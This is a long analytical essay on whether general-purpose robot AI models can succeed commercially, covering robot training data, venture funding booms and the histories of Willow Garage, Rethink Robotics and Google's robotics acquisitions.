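Physical Intelligence and Skild AI both want to sell a model that can run almost any robot. The best evidence so far that this can work comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The company had collected data on folding laundry with a small two-armed robot, then tested the model on folding T-shirts with a pair of much heavier industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. The model folded the shirts consistently, and succeeded as often as the people who had recorded the original demonstrations did when they first steered the heavy arms. Those people had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience.

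This experiment tests the teleoperation argument by having software and people control the same body, and they did equally well. The result also counts against Beard's estimate that data from a different machine are 100 to 1,000 times less useful. But the model's training data included the heavy arms doing other jobs, and the operators would probably have improved after a day with them. Skild AI reports that its model can control robots it never trained on, even with stilts attached to their legs, but the stilts demonstration involves walking, which is a different skill from handling objects.

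Robots have more trouble with new tasks than their models have with new bodies. When Physical Intelligence told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then train the model on that coaching so that the robot worked alone. After a long search of the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from a public dataset. McCormick and Beard argue that these models only fill the gaps between examples in their training data, so a robot that folds shirts can't hang up a jacket. The air fryer test suggests that the models can fill fairly wide gaps.

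The companies expect a shared model to make each installation cheaper. Physical Intelligence (2026) compares a robot developer with someone writing an app that needs to understand language. The app's author can rent an existing language model, but the robot developer has to build the controllers, the data system and the model before starting on the job itself. In October 2026 the company began letting customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. In *Toward a Horizontal Robotics Platform*, the venture investor Hsu (2024) suggests the result could resemble Android, the phone software on which many companies build their own products.

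Ultra, a customer of Physical Intelligence whose robots pack online orders, says its machines fit into existing workstations and start useful work within hours. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that, according to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, can learn a new task from one demonstration without further training, though the tasks so far are simple and short. If such results hold up at customers' sites, they would remove a good part of the cost of integration, but someone would still have to supply a gripper, get the robot through a safety inspection and connect it to the warehouse's order system.

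### Learning from robots at work

The most ambitious claim is that robots doing paid work will produce data that improves the next model, which will let robots take on more jobs. Hausman describes the cost of this data as "basically negative", because customers pay for the work that produces it.

There is some direct evidence for this. Weave, a San Francisco company whose robots fold clothes in a laundromat, compared two versions of the same Physical Intelligence model, one with Weave's own data in its general training and one without. With the data, repeated failures to grasp a garment fell by 42%, and people had to intervene half as often per load. Ultra ran a similar comparison and found that its robots packed more items an hour.

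Comparing two versions of one model is the right way to test the claim, because only the data should differ. But in both comparisons, a company's data helped with that company's own job. A seller of general models needs laundry data to help the next customer pack boxes, and neither comparison measured that. If the benefit stays within one job, entering each new market will be expensive.

A company that sells only software may also have trouble getting data. Eric Jang, who led AI work at the humanoid maker 1X, took the software side, writing in 2024 that "the hardware is ready". But he warned that a company selling an "almighty brain" would depend on robot makers and their customers, who might not want to share their recordings. 1X builds its own robots, and Physical Intelligence builds much of its own hardware, according to Levine, so even the best-known advocates of the software view don't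 simply buy their robots from others.

Patel also asked why robots would learn jobs from being used when language models, which already have a huge number of users, haven't learned every office job that way. Levine answered that physical mistakes are easier to notice and correct. A badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can try again, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. This argument is weaker for physical mistakes that are hard to see, such as a slightly loose screw, which may look fine until the product reaches its buyer.

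### The 100,000-year data gap

Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, expects robot models to follow the path of language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, objects that language models could learn from the internet, while robots have no comparable source of data. He described the size of this gap in a 2025 *Science Robotics* article and explained it in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

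Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. This is consistent with the trillions of words that the largest models learn from. Someone who read 240 words a minute and never slept would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years.

Teleoperation can't produce 100,000 years of experience, because eight hours of steering yields only eight hours of data. A thousand operators each working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four centuries to record that much, which is about 877 million hours. Goldberg thinks the true requirement is even larger, because moving things is more complex than writing about them. He doesn't expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

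The number conveys scale memorably, but it is a flawed measurement because nobody knows how many hours of reading equal an hour of folding shirts. An hour of robot data contains an enormous number of images, but Levine notes that each is nearly identical to the one before. He prefers to compare his company's data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, which he recalls being ten to a hundred times larger. A robot model also starts with what its vision-language model learned from the web. Levine says nobody knows how much data a general robot will need, and that it is more useful to ask how much it needs to start paying for itself.

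One reply to Goldberg is that robots can learn from videos of people. Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) argues that teleoperation covers too few places because it requires a robot on site, while people have filmed themselves almost everywhere. McCormick and Beard report that Skild taught robots several household tasks from video plus an hour of robot data for each. Goldberg answers that video doesn't give a hand's exact motion in three dimensions, and Brooks would add that it leaves out the forces. Levine partly agrees. He says that watching a year of assorted sport is poor preparation for playing tennis, but that people who know beforehand they will have to play can watch for what matters. He thinks a model that has learned by controlling real robots will likewise get more out of video, because that training helps it pick out what matters for its task.

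Generalist got around part of this problem by giving people cheap wearable devices that record what they do as they work. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours of data, which is only 57 years by Goldberg's measure. The general training for GEN-1 included no robot data, and the company then used about an hour of robot data for each task. Its previous model had averaged a 64% success rate on its test tasks with this kind of general training and 19% without it. Since the model was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that recordings of people can teach robots. It also suggests that a model can become useful for simple tasks with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total, though it doesn't show how much data a robot butler would need.

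Simulation is the other way to get data without robots. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* says that a truly general model needs trillions of examples and that the real world can't supply them soon, so the company trains first on simulations and internet video. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for running and backflips, but says it has not worked for skilled use of the hands, where the result depends on small details of contact and friction. NVIDIA and Skild are developing software that simulates touch and grip more accurately. In a separate project, NVIDIA used artificial data to teach a humanoid model 12 kinds of action that nobody had demonstrated by teleoperation, and it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 13% for the previous version. Levine's more basic reservation is that a simulator lets a robot rehearse but can't contain facts about the world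 that nobody has put into it, and those have to come from experience.

The remaining source of data is robots at work, and here Goldberg agrees with the companies he criticises. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. He disagrees about how to get the first robots into service. He wants engineers to use conventional mathematics and models of the environment to make a robot good enough to sell, then let it learn on the job. His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sort packages in warehouses and improve with the data they collect. Beard takes much the same approach with screwdriving. Physical Intelligence and Generalist expect to make robots good enough to sell mainly by training large models first.

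NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes a problem that all these companies face. Robots need enough data to be reliable enough for wide deployment, but they can't collect that data until they are widely deployed. Until paying customers make wide deployment possible, investors have to pay for the robots, the operators and the training.

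## The view that funding cycles produce the failures

Investors who fund robots before there are customers need their money back on a schedule. A venture capital fund usually runs for about ten years, and its managers spend the first few choosing companies, so a startup may have six or seven years to become worth selling. If Brooks is right that a robot needs ten years or more to go from laboratory to customer, even a company that does everything well can run out of time.

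On this view, companies promise too much because they compete for capital, and many lose their funding at the same time, when the promised results are due. Whether the founders trained as programmers or as mechanical engineers should make little difference to whether a company fails.

### Gartner's curve

The best-known model of such a rise and fall is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time, in five stages. A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking (the "innovation trigger"). Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", when more people use the technology but there is still more hype than proof. In the "trough of disillusionment", early users report poor performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", people learn what the technology is good for,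 and on the "plateau of productivity" it becomes ordinary. According to Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese-language report on AI, technologies commonly take three to five years to go through all the stages, and some drop out on the way.

The evidence that recovery follows a slump is thin, though a robot company in trouble can cite the curve to reassure investors. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, found that internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors all had periods of hype, but that the patterns varied a great deal.

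Researchers also disagree about what the curve measures. Gartner's 2003 version plotted visibility, and the current one plots expectations. Visibility can rise while expectations fall, since newspapers write a great deal about a company that has just collapsed. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, count this ambiguity among the model's weaknesses. They also describe a study more favorable to the model, in which Alkemade and Suurs analyzed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuel technologies they followed.

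Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found nobody who had gone back to check Gartner's old hype cycle charts, so he did it himself. As he recounts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the first chart, from 1995, included a programming style that became universal, emergent computing, which vanished from view, and speech recognition, which looked nearly ready but took decades longer. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion from the charts of 2000 to 2016 that the median technology doesn't follow the curve. He thinks people believe in the curve because they remember the technologies that came back.

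The Economist extended Mullany's work in a 2024 analysis, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half fall into the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). The estimates are rough because they rely partly on Gartner's judgement of where each technology stood. Still, a technology in the trough seems somewhat more likely to stay there than to recover, so the estimates do little to support asking investors to wait.

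### How a promise becomes an obligation

The hype cycle describes how expectations rise and fall but doesn't explain why. Sociologists' explanation starts from the idea that talk about the future changes what people do now. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) described expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". When a founder predicts a robot in every warehouse and an investor believes it, engineers leave other jobs to build the robots, and the prediction becomes slightly more likely to come true.

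Promises about a technology matter most when there is the least evidence to check them against. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that they are especially important before a market exists, when nobody has yet shown that the technology is useful but somebody has to keep paying for it. A buyer can ask how often a welding arm has broken down over the past three years, but can judge a household humanoid only by a forecast and a video.

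The money then creates obligations. In 1993 Harro van Lente called this a promise-requirement cycle, because once other people accept a promise, they start to require that it be kept. Neura, a German robot maker, has such requirements written into its funding. It announced a round of up to $1.4 billion in June 2026, but Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reported that the full sum depends on milestones. Milestones protect investors from paying for nothing, but they can also commit a company to a plan before it knows what customers want.

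Funding attracts competitors and more funding. Apptronik, a humanoid maker, raised $415 million in February 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026), so many investors then approached the company that it reopened the round and raised about $520 million more, at around three times the earlier valuation. Competitors that wanted to hire the same engineers then had to raise more too.

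A boom can continue even if many people in it have doubts. Shi and Herniman summarise the sociologist Kornelia Konrad's work on collective expectations, which people take for granted and feel pressure to act on. A car maker whose engineers think humanoids are overrated may still run a pilot because its competitors are running them. Konrad also suggests that expectations can turn because of a disappointing project, progress in a competing technology, or a change of mood in the financial markets that may have nothing to do with robots.

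Companies that make modest claims do badly in the competition for funding, even when investors aren't fooled by bolder ones. Suppose one company plans a robot for a single warehouse job and has a 50% chance of becoming worth $100 million. Its expected value is $50 million. A second company promises a general-purpose robot and has a 2% chance of becoming worth $50 billion, so its expected value is $1 billion. A sensible investor with many bets would pay far more for the second company, even while expecting it to fail. The first company's founder may respond by describing the warehouse robot as a step towards a general-purpose one.

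If investors reason this way, a long list of failed robot companies is roughly what one would expect, even if those investors understood the risks perfectly.

The funding figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Colossus reports that the largest tenth of early-stage robotics investments made up less than half of the money in 2021 and more than 80% in 2024. Six companies working on general-purpose robots or the AI for them received over a third of all robotics venture funding in 2024. But plenty of companies with a narrower focus still find investors. Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, counted 127 rounds in December 2025 alone, including some for construction and health robots.

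### The factory robots of the 1980s

American industry had a robot boom in the early 1980s. Time magazine reported in July 1987 that five years earlier people had expected sales of as much as $4 billion by 1990, and that bankers had been eager to finance the expansion. Craig Jennings of the robot maker Motoman had heard a more cautious forecast of $1 billion. He said in *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications* (2001) that the industry eventually reached that figure, with sales of $1.25 billion in 1999. In 1990, manufacturers ordered a record $517.4 million worth of robots from US companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). That was about an eighth of the $4 billion forecast.

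Robot sales grew quickly at first. Trade association figures in the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) show shipments rising from $194 million in 1983 to $443 million in 1985, then stalling at $441 million in 1986. The US Commerce Department, which counted differently and reported lower sales, found 75 robot makers in 1984 and 60 in 1986.

General Motors accounted for about 40% of the robotics market, so the industry was in trouble when the company cancelled several large orders. In *That Was Then* (LaWell, 2017), Jeff Burnstein, who had joined the trade association in 1983, says that IBM, General Electric, Westinghouse and Bendix then decided to leave robotics. Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that most of the leading American suppliers had stayed away from the industry's exhibition in Chicago.

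The companies that left robotics had different strengths: IBM made computers, Westinghouse electrical equipment and Cincinnati Milacron machine tools. This is good evidence for the funding view, since managers' preference for software can't have had much to do with a slump that drove out both a computer company and a machine-tool company within a few years.

But the slump explains when these companies left better than why they had been losing money. The Commerce Department's 1991 *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* shows that shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to about $150.6 million, while imports doubled from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Ignoring exports and inflation, the two add up to $314 million in 1984 and $332 million in 1989. American factories were still spending roughly as much on robots, but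 they were importing more of them.

The Commerce Department and the Chicago Fed partly blamed American designs. Many of the early machines were complicated, expensive and needed frequent maintenance, while Japanese and European robots were often mechanically simpler. One large American producer chose hydraulic arms just as the market moved to electric ones. The Chicago Fed thought that researchers had put too much effort into imitating the way people work and too little into finding factory jobs for the robots they already had. Brooks now makes much the same complaint about humanoids. Many American roboticists replied by blaming manufacturers for being too timid to install the first robots.

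Japanese makers also had more help from their government, which offered them cheap loans and gave tax incentives to the factories that bought or leased their robots. Public money thus created customers as well as suppliers, which venture capital seldom does. The resulting home market let the makers test their machines and bring down costs before they exported much. By 1991 Japan had 176,000 industrial robots and the United States had 37,000.

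Inflated forecasts probably did some damage of their own. American robot makers used only 54% of their capacity in 1989, which suggests they had built factories for demand that never came. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and its yearly investment fell from a peak of $22 million to $6.5 million.

Some of the survivors became something close to software-first companies. They imported plain robot arms, mainly from Japan, and added programs and vision systems. By 1991 the Commerce Department found only a few small American firms left, most of them making sensors and accessories for foreign arms. This group complicates any count of failures by type of company, because many of these firms started buying hardware only after their own had failed to make money.

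### The money since 2023

The present boom is much larger. Venture investment in robotics reached a record $5.2 billion in 2024, according to Colossus. It also reports that US companies taking robots to new markets received $26 billion over a decade but made little progress beyond pilots. Keay puts total investment in 2025 at about $35 billion, but her tally covers far more kinds of company, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figure. Bullish forecasts from Tesla's Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang have helped raise expectations.

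Robotics companies' valuations have risen faster than their products have developed. Physical Intelligence's valuation more than quadrupled in the seven months between its public launch in March 2024 and the release of its first prototype model. Figure's rose nearly fivefold in less than a year. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks complains that startups reach valuations in the billions before they ship a product, some in their first round of funding. He thinks humanoid robots attract investors by looking human, just as chatbots attract them with fluent language.

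Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that Figure raised $1 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, when it had shipped about 150 robots and had negligible revenue. FANUC, with yearly revenue of about $5.5 billion and more than a million robots installed, had a market value of about $36 billion at the time. Investors were therefore valuing Figure at about $260 million for each robot it had shipped, and FANUC at less than $36,000 for each robot installed.

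Part of this gap comes from how private companies are valued. Figure's new investors bought about a fortieth of the company, and the $39 billion valuation is calculated as if every other share were worth as much as theirs. Anyone who thinks FANUC is overpriced can sell its shares or bet against them, but a private startup is hard to bet against, so the most optimistic investors set its price.

Activant Capital also points out that Figure's $39 billion valuation exceeded the $38 billion that Goldman Sachs, in early 2024, had forecast for the entire humanoid market in 2035. That comparison is a little unfair, because a market's size is one year's sales and a company's value reflects many years of profit. A better test is how much Figure would have to sell to justify its valuation. An investor who wants 20% a year for ten years, a modest return for such a risky investment, needs Figure to be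 worth 39 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $240 billion, in 2035. FANUC was worth about 6.5 times its yearly revenue. At that ratio, Figure would need yearly sales of about $37 billion, almost the entire market that Goldman Sachs forecast.

Figure's price makes sense if humanoids become a much bigger business than Goldman Sachs expected, and that forecast may be far too low. The price also makes sense if making humanoids turns out to be as profitable as writing software, because Figure might then deserve a higher ratio than FANUC. Figure's investors may expect both a larger market and software-like profits.

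Order books need the same care as valuations. The London company Humanoid raised $152 million in July 2026 and claimed 34,000 pre-orders for its robots (Stanciuc, 2026, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*). The whole industry shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. If most of those pre-orders became paid orders, one young company would have to build nearly as many robots as the whole industry shipped in that time. But a pre-order costs a customer much less than a robot, and some of these customers will surely change their minds.

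### What a demonstration leaves out

Before a company has sales, a demonstration is the best evidence it can show investors, so it has a reason to assign its best engineers to demonstrations. Demonstrations are easy to misread even when no one is lying about them.

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. People were apparently operating them remotely. Like PR1's videos, the event was evidence that the hardware could do the job, but it showed almost nothing about whether the robots could do it autonomously.

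In Unitree's dance shows, including one on China's televised New Year gala, the robots keep their balance through fast, difficult routines, which takes strong, well-controlled motors. But the engineers know every step in advance and can practise on the same flat stage until the routine works, so the robots hardly have to handle anything new. Acrobatics are also what robots learn best in simulation, so a dance shows what is easiest for them, even though a backflip looks much harder to most people than doing up a button.

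Videos can also hide failed takes. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that manages a task only one time in five would be useless to a factory, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a video needs only one success. Viewers also can't see how many people were standing by to help, how long the robot ran before it overheated, or what it cost.

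A company can answer most of these objections by publishing an unedited recording of a whole shift, along with the number of attempts and every intervention. Few do, and a startup that showed its robot failing twice an hour would compete for money with others that showed no failures.

Some customers buy humanoids to put on a show. HumanoidMegaHub reports that humanoid shipments rose 45% to more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. A theme park that buys a dancing robot gets what it saw in the video. These sales are real and may keep some makers in business for years. An investor who takes them as a sign that factories want humanoids is mistaken, and neither the robot maker nor the theme park has any reason to correct the mistake.

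### Booms that paid off

A funding boom is weak evidence of whether a technology will work. In the 19th century, British investors including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill put money into railway shares. The market crashed, but the companies used the capital they had raised to build a network that transformed the economy. The internet boom of the 1990s ended in a crash in 2000, and The Economist counts 135 large dotcom companies that failed afterwards. Telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that the internet came to depend on.

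Other technologies took different paths. Cloud computing grew steadily without a crash, while the idea of a 3D printer in every home was popular for a time and has not come back. Driverless vehicles had a boom in the 2010s. Some Chinese robot startups have already closed during the current boom, but closures alone don't show which of these paths humanoids are on.

The railway and dotcom cases also show that a technology can succeed while most of the companies selling it fail. Factory robots are a slower example. Burnstein says the industry reached the level of use predicted for the early 1980s only in 2005. The forecasters were right that robot use would grow that much, but the growth came about two decades later than they predicted, too late to help Westinghouse.

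It is less clear what a robot boom would leave behind. Railway track and cables last for decades, so a new owner can buy them cheaply after a crash and keep using them. Robots wear out much sooner, and a trained model may be out of date within a year or two. Recordings of robots at work would keep some of their value if the next owner's robots could learn from them. Cheaper motors and robot hands might be the most useful thing left, because other companies could buy them no matter which companies had gone bankrupt.

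Funding cycles can't be the whole explanation for the failures. Investors lose faith when robots do less than their makers promised, and that shortfall has its own cause. It might be poor hands, costly installation or software that couldn't cope with a blocked corridor, all of which fall under the other two explanations. Still, if investors favour the boldest promises, the companies in the record are unusually ambitious. Their failures are a good reason to distrust what founders say while raising money, but weaker evidence about what a more cautious company could have built.

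GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and FANUC, survived the 1980s slump that drove many others out of the market. Car makers withdrew $90 million of orders, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987. It then looked for customers in other industries, raised their share of its business from 10–15% to 40%, and reached record sales of $223 million in 1990. It imported most of its machinery from Japan, where FANUC already made robots in large numbers. It also had two wealthy parent companies, so it did not depend on venture capitalists being willing to wait for returns.

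## General-purpose robots that never paid: Willow Garage, Rethink Robotics, Google and K-Scale

GMFanuc survived the 1980s partly because its owners could wait for returns. Willow Garage, a robotics company in Menlo Park, California, also had a patient owner, who didn't ask for a profit during most of the time it operated. The company closed without finding customers outside research laboratories.

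### Willow Garage

Willow Garage's founder, Scott Hassan, had made his fortune in software. Alsever (2010) reports in *A universal language for robots* that he helped write Google's first code at Stanford and later sold an email-list company to Yahoo for stock worth $413 million. In 2006 he bought an office building and asked Steve Cousins, a computer scientist from the Xerox and IBM research laboratories, to join a company there. Cousins (2025) recalls in *Real-World Robotics* that he refused at first because Hassan hadn't said what the company would do.

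Willow Garage began with a self-driving car and an autonomous boat, then added a personal robot and soon dropped everything else. Cousins wanted the leaders of Stanford's self-driving car team, but Google had already hired them. For the personal robot, he recruited the Stanford students who had built the PR1, and they went on to build the PR2. Although Willow Garage's funding came from software money, the people who designed its robot had already built one.

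Willow Garage wanted to stop every university laboratory from building its own robot and writing its own software from scratch. If they all had the same machine and the same free programs, they could build on one another's work. Scientific American reported that Keenan Wyrobek hoped other firms would then make standard parts and bring the price down, much as personal computers became cheaper once manufacturers settled on Windows and Intel chips. The company didn't promise a robot butler any time soon, and its motto put impact first and return on capital second.

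Hassan paid for this himself. *The Last Days of Willow Garage, Robotics Hotbed* (2014) put his spending at about $20 million a year, which would come to roughly $120 million over six years. The annual figure is the only one published, so it deserves some caution. Alsever reported that the PR2 cost tens of millions of dollars to design and build, and that Willow spent another $4.5 million giving robots to 11 institutions. Other laboratories could buy one for $400,000, or $280,000 if they had contributed to open-source software, but neither price came close to earning a profit.

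Seven engineers taught the PR2 to play pool in a week, and in another week-long project it learned to fetch a beer from a refrigerator. But in an article for IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, Cousins admitted that nobody would pay $400,000 for either service, so there was little interest in maintaining the code or fixing its faults. He puts the number of PR2s at about 50, while History of Information's *Unbounded Robotics Intends to Sell the First Mass-Produced and Widely Sold Robot* quotes a count of 43 from October 2013. Some laboratories still use theirs after 15 years, mostly with new computers and sensors, which suggests that the machinery was well made.

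In 2011 Willow started looking for a market and planned a much cheaper robot for 2014, but it ran out of time. In February 2013 the company announced it would try to become self-sustaining, according to Robohub's *Willow Garage changing* (2013), and The Robot Report wrote that Hassan would stop funding it within three months. He wanted the staff for Suitable Technologies, which sold Beam, a video screen on wheels that someone could drive around an office remotely.

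Hassan explained the decision to Ackerman in the interview *Scott Hassan on Willow Garage and the Future of Suitable Technologies*. He said that he had been too optimistic about autonomous robots and that the biggest problem was finding a market. Making the PR2 affordable would also have been a huge challenge. Yet he insisted that "Robotics is really a software problem." Beam needed no autonomy because a person supplied the intelligence, and leaving out arms made it cheap to build.

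The hype cycle doesn't explain his change of mind well, because other investors were becoming keener on robots at the time. Google bought two of Willow's eight spin-off companies in late 2013. Because Willow depended on one rich man, it didn't have to make inflated promises to investors, but it risked losing its funding if he lost interest. Cousins had seen this before at Interval Research, a laboratory that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had promised to fund for ten years but closed after eight.

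Melonee Wise, later of Agility, left Willow to found Unbounded Robotics, whose one-armed UBR-1 cost $35,000, less than a tenth of the PR2's price. The UBR-1 might have shown whether price was the obstacle, but the company closed in 2014 before many customers could try it. According to an email quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Unbounded Robotics to Shut Down Due to Issues With Willow Garage*, the terms of its departure from Willow prevented it from raising money.

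Willow's free software, the Robot Operating System (ROS), did much better than its robots. ROS is a collection of programs and conventions that let a robot's cameras, motors and planning software exchange messages. In 2009 the company's summer interns complained that the code changed too fast for them to build on, so the software team spent months on a stable release, automatic tests and tutorials. The interns took ROS back to their universities, where other students adopted it. Cousins compares the spread to a pandemic. Close to 1,000 people now attend the annual ROS conference.

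Software attracts investors because it costs little to copy. This was true of Willow Garage's Robot Operating System (ROS), but the company gave it away. Colin Angle, the head of iRobot, objected at the time that free software would let other countries exploit valuable inventions.

The programs also left a lot of work for anyone who wanted to sell a robot. Cousins's next company, Savioke, made a small wheeled robot for deliveries to hotel rooms. Savioke found that ROS's navigation wasn't good enough for hotels, although researchers had considered navigation a solved problem before Willow existed and Willow had then developed its own solution for ROS. In one hospital, sunlight crossed a corridor at two in the afternoon and blinded the robot, which stopped until engineers wrote software that Cousins calls virtual sunglasses.

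Savioke still struggled to sell its robots after their navigation improved. Cousins had told investors that the United States had 50,000 hotels and each might need three robots. He then learned that Marriott and similar chains don't own most of the hotels that carry their names, so he had to sell to one building owner at a time. Only about 15% of American guests wanted deliveries. Hotels across China now use robots much like Savioke's, so the machine was evidently practical.

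Willow Garage's history is good evidence that a very capable robot can cost too much for any job it can do. Better autonomy would have made those jobs more valuable, but they would have had to be worth far more to justify a $400,000 robot. The company is often used as an example of software people underestimating hardware, but its history is weaker evidence for that. Hassan did underestimate how hard robots would be, but Willow built its own complex machine.

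### Rethink Robotics

Rethink Robotics took the opposite approach to price. Rodney Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded it in Boston in 2008. Brooks trained in mathematics and computer science, ran MIT's main computer science and AI laboratory, and had already co-founded iRobot. He had made a bold promise about robots himself before he warned about what humanoids lack.

Rethink promised a robot for small and medium-sized factories that had never used one. Workers could stand beside it without a cage and teach it a new job by moving its arms, with no need for a programmer. Its first product, Baxter, came out in 2012 with two arms, an animated face and a price of $22,000. By that June, before Rethink had sold any robots, it had raised $62 million. The total reached $149.5 million, as Crowe (2018), in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*, reported. (Baxter ran on ROS, so Willow's software was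 at least inside a commercial robot.)

Baxter's joints made it safe and cheap. In an ordinary robot arm, a motor turns the joint through a gearbox, with as little give as possible. Rethink put a spring between the gearbox and the joint, an arrangement called a series elastic actuator. If the arm hit someone, the spring absorbed part of the blow and gave the robot more time to brake. The spring also allowed the robot to measure force with a sensor that read the spring's twist, because a turning force T twists a spring of stiffness k through an angle θ = T/k.

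The drawback follows from the same equation. Suppose a one-metre arm of negligible weight holds a 1 kg part and has a shoulder spring of 1,000 newton-metres per radian. The part exerts a torque of about 10 newton-metres on the shoulder, so the spring twists by 0.01 radians and the hand sags by a centimetre. Software can correct a steady sag, but the hand also bounces whenever it stops, in this case at √(1,000/1)/2π, or about five times a second. The robot must wait for the bouncing to die away, cancel it with very good control software, or move slowly from the start. Even short delays matter in a factory, where the robot repeats the same job all day.

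Paul Maeder, a mechanical engineer who invested in Rethink and sat on its board, explained in ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* that force sensing was meant to tell the robot where its arm was, so the company could use cheap motors instead of precise ones. This saved money on hardware, but the software to compensate for the springs cost more than expected. By then the springs were so central to the design that Rethink would have had to start again to remove them. The roboticist Ilian Bonev told Crowe that the company had probably spent too much effort trying to fix hardware problems with software.

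Although Rethink designed its own joints, it was partly software-first because it relied on software to recover the lost precision. Sergey Levine now recommends a similar approach for cheap arms. Rethink's failure shows that an investor should ask whether the software can already make up for the cheap parts. It doesn't refute Levine, because Rethink's software in 2012 was far less capable than Physical Intelligence's is today.

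Rapid-Line, a metalworking company in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload its cutting machines. The robots kept missing their target positions, and staff spent so long troubleshooting that the company sold them when orders for the part they handled fell. Cox Container in Alabama was happier with Sawyer, a more precise one-armed robot that Rethink introduced in 2015. Cox used it to pack plastic containers, but had to get a custom gripper from a local machine shop and received little help when a software update went wrong. Of the four customers ASME interviewed, only Cox still used its Rethink robots.

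The best evidence on Rethink comes from Universal Robots, a Danish company founded in 2005 that wanted the same customers and also sold arms that could work beside people. Its engineers kept the stiff joints and precise gearboxes of a conventional robot and added sensors that stopped the arm after a bump. It sold only the arm and made it easy for other companies to supply grippers and cameras.

Universal easily outsold Rethink, despite charging roughly twice as much. Maeder put the price of Sawyer with accessories at about $26,000, while Universal's robots started closer to $50,000. By September 2015 Rethink had sold just over 1,000 robots, many of them to universities. Universal had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. It was already profitable, and Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, bought it in 2015 for $284 million, plus a possible $65 million more.

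Numatic Engineering, a Californian distributor, sold no robots in its first year as a Rethink distributor. After it took on Universal's range, it sold one in the first week and 18 in the first year. Its president criticised Baxter harshly, but he now sells a rival's robots, and Rethink did not reply to Crowe about the joints. However, Maeder gives much the same account, even though he had every reason to defend his investment.

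Customers also didn't want the flexibility that made Rethink's robots special. Maeder says manufacturers seldom rearrange their production lines, so they didn't much care how quickly they could retrain a robot. They didn't know what to do with two arms either. In a 2012 talk, Brooks had admitted that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and said he didn't know whether buyers would come to value its other qualities. Universities did value them, and many research laboratories had a Baxter. Ruzena Bajcsy of Berkeley used the robots every week in a course with 150 students.

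Rethink was running out of cash by 2018, and its board looked for a buyer. Maeder says a Chinese company backed out because it feared objections from the US government committee that reviews foreign investments. Rethink closed on 3 October, and the German automation company Hahn bought its patents and designs.

Rethink might have survived with a different buyer, or in a calmer year for relations between the US and China. But a lack of funding can't explain why it needed rescuing, since Universal made money in the same market with far less press attention. Rethink's history is the clearest support here for the view that hardware and the choice of job decide whether a robot makes money. It is also evidence against blaming the failure simply on a lack of intelligence, because a smarter Baxter might have moved accurately enough, but Universal's customers already had an arm that did.

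### Google and OpenAI

Google had enough money to wait longer than any venture capitalist. In the second half of 2013, it bought at least eight robot companies, including Willow's spin-offs Industrial Perception and Redwood Robotics. Andy Rubin, who had created Android, led the effort but left in 2014, before the group had released a product.

The best known of the companies was Boston Dynamics, which had built its reputation on the mechanics of robots that could run and balance. In 2016, Bloomberg reported that executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't expect it to produce a marketable robot within the next few years. Google sold it to the Japanese company SoftBank in a deal announced the following year. So Google lost patience with a company that specialized in hardware as readily as Hassan had with the PR2.

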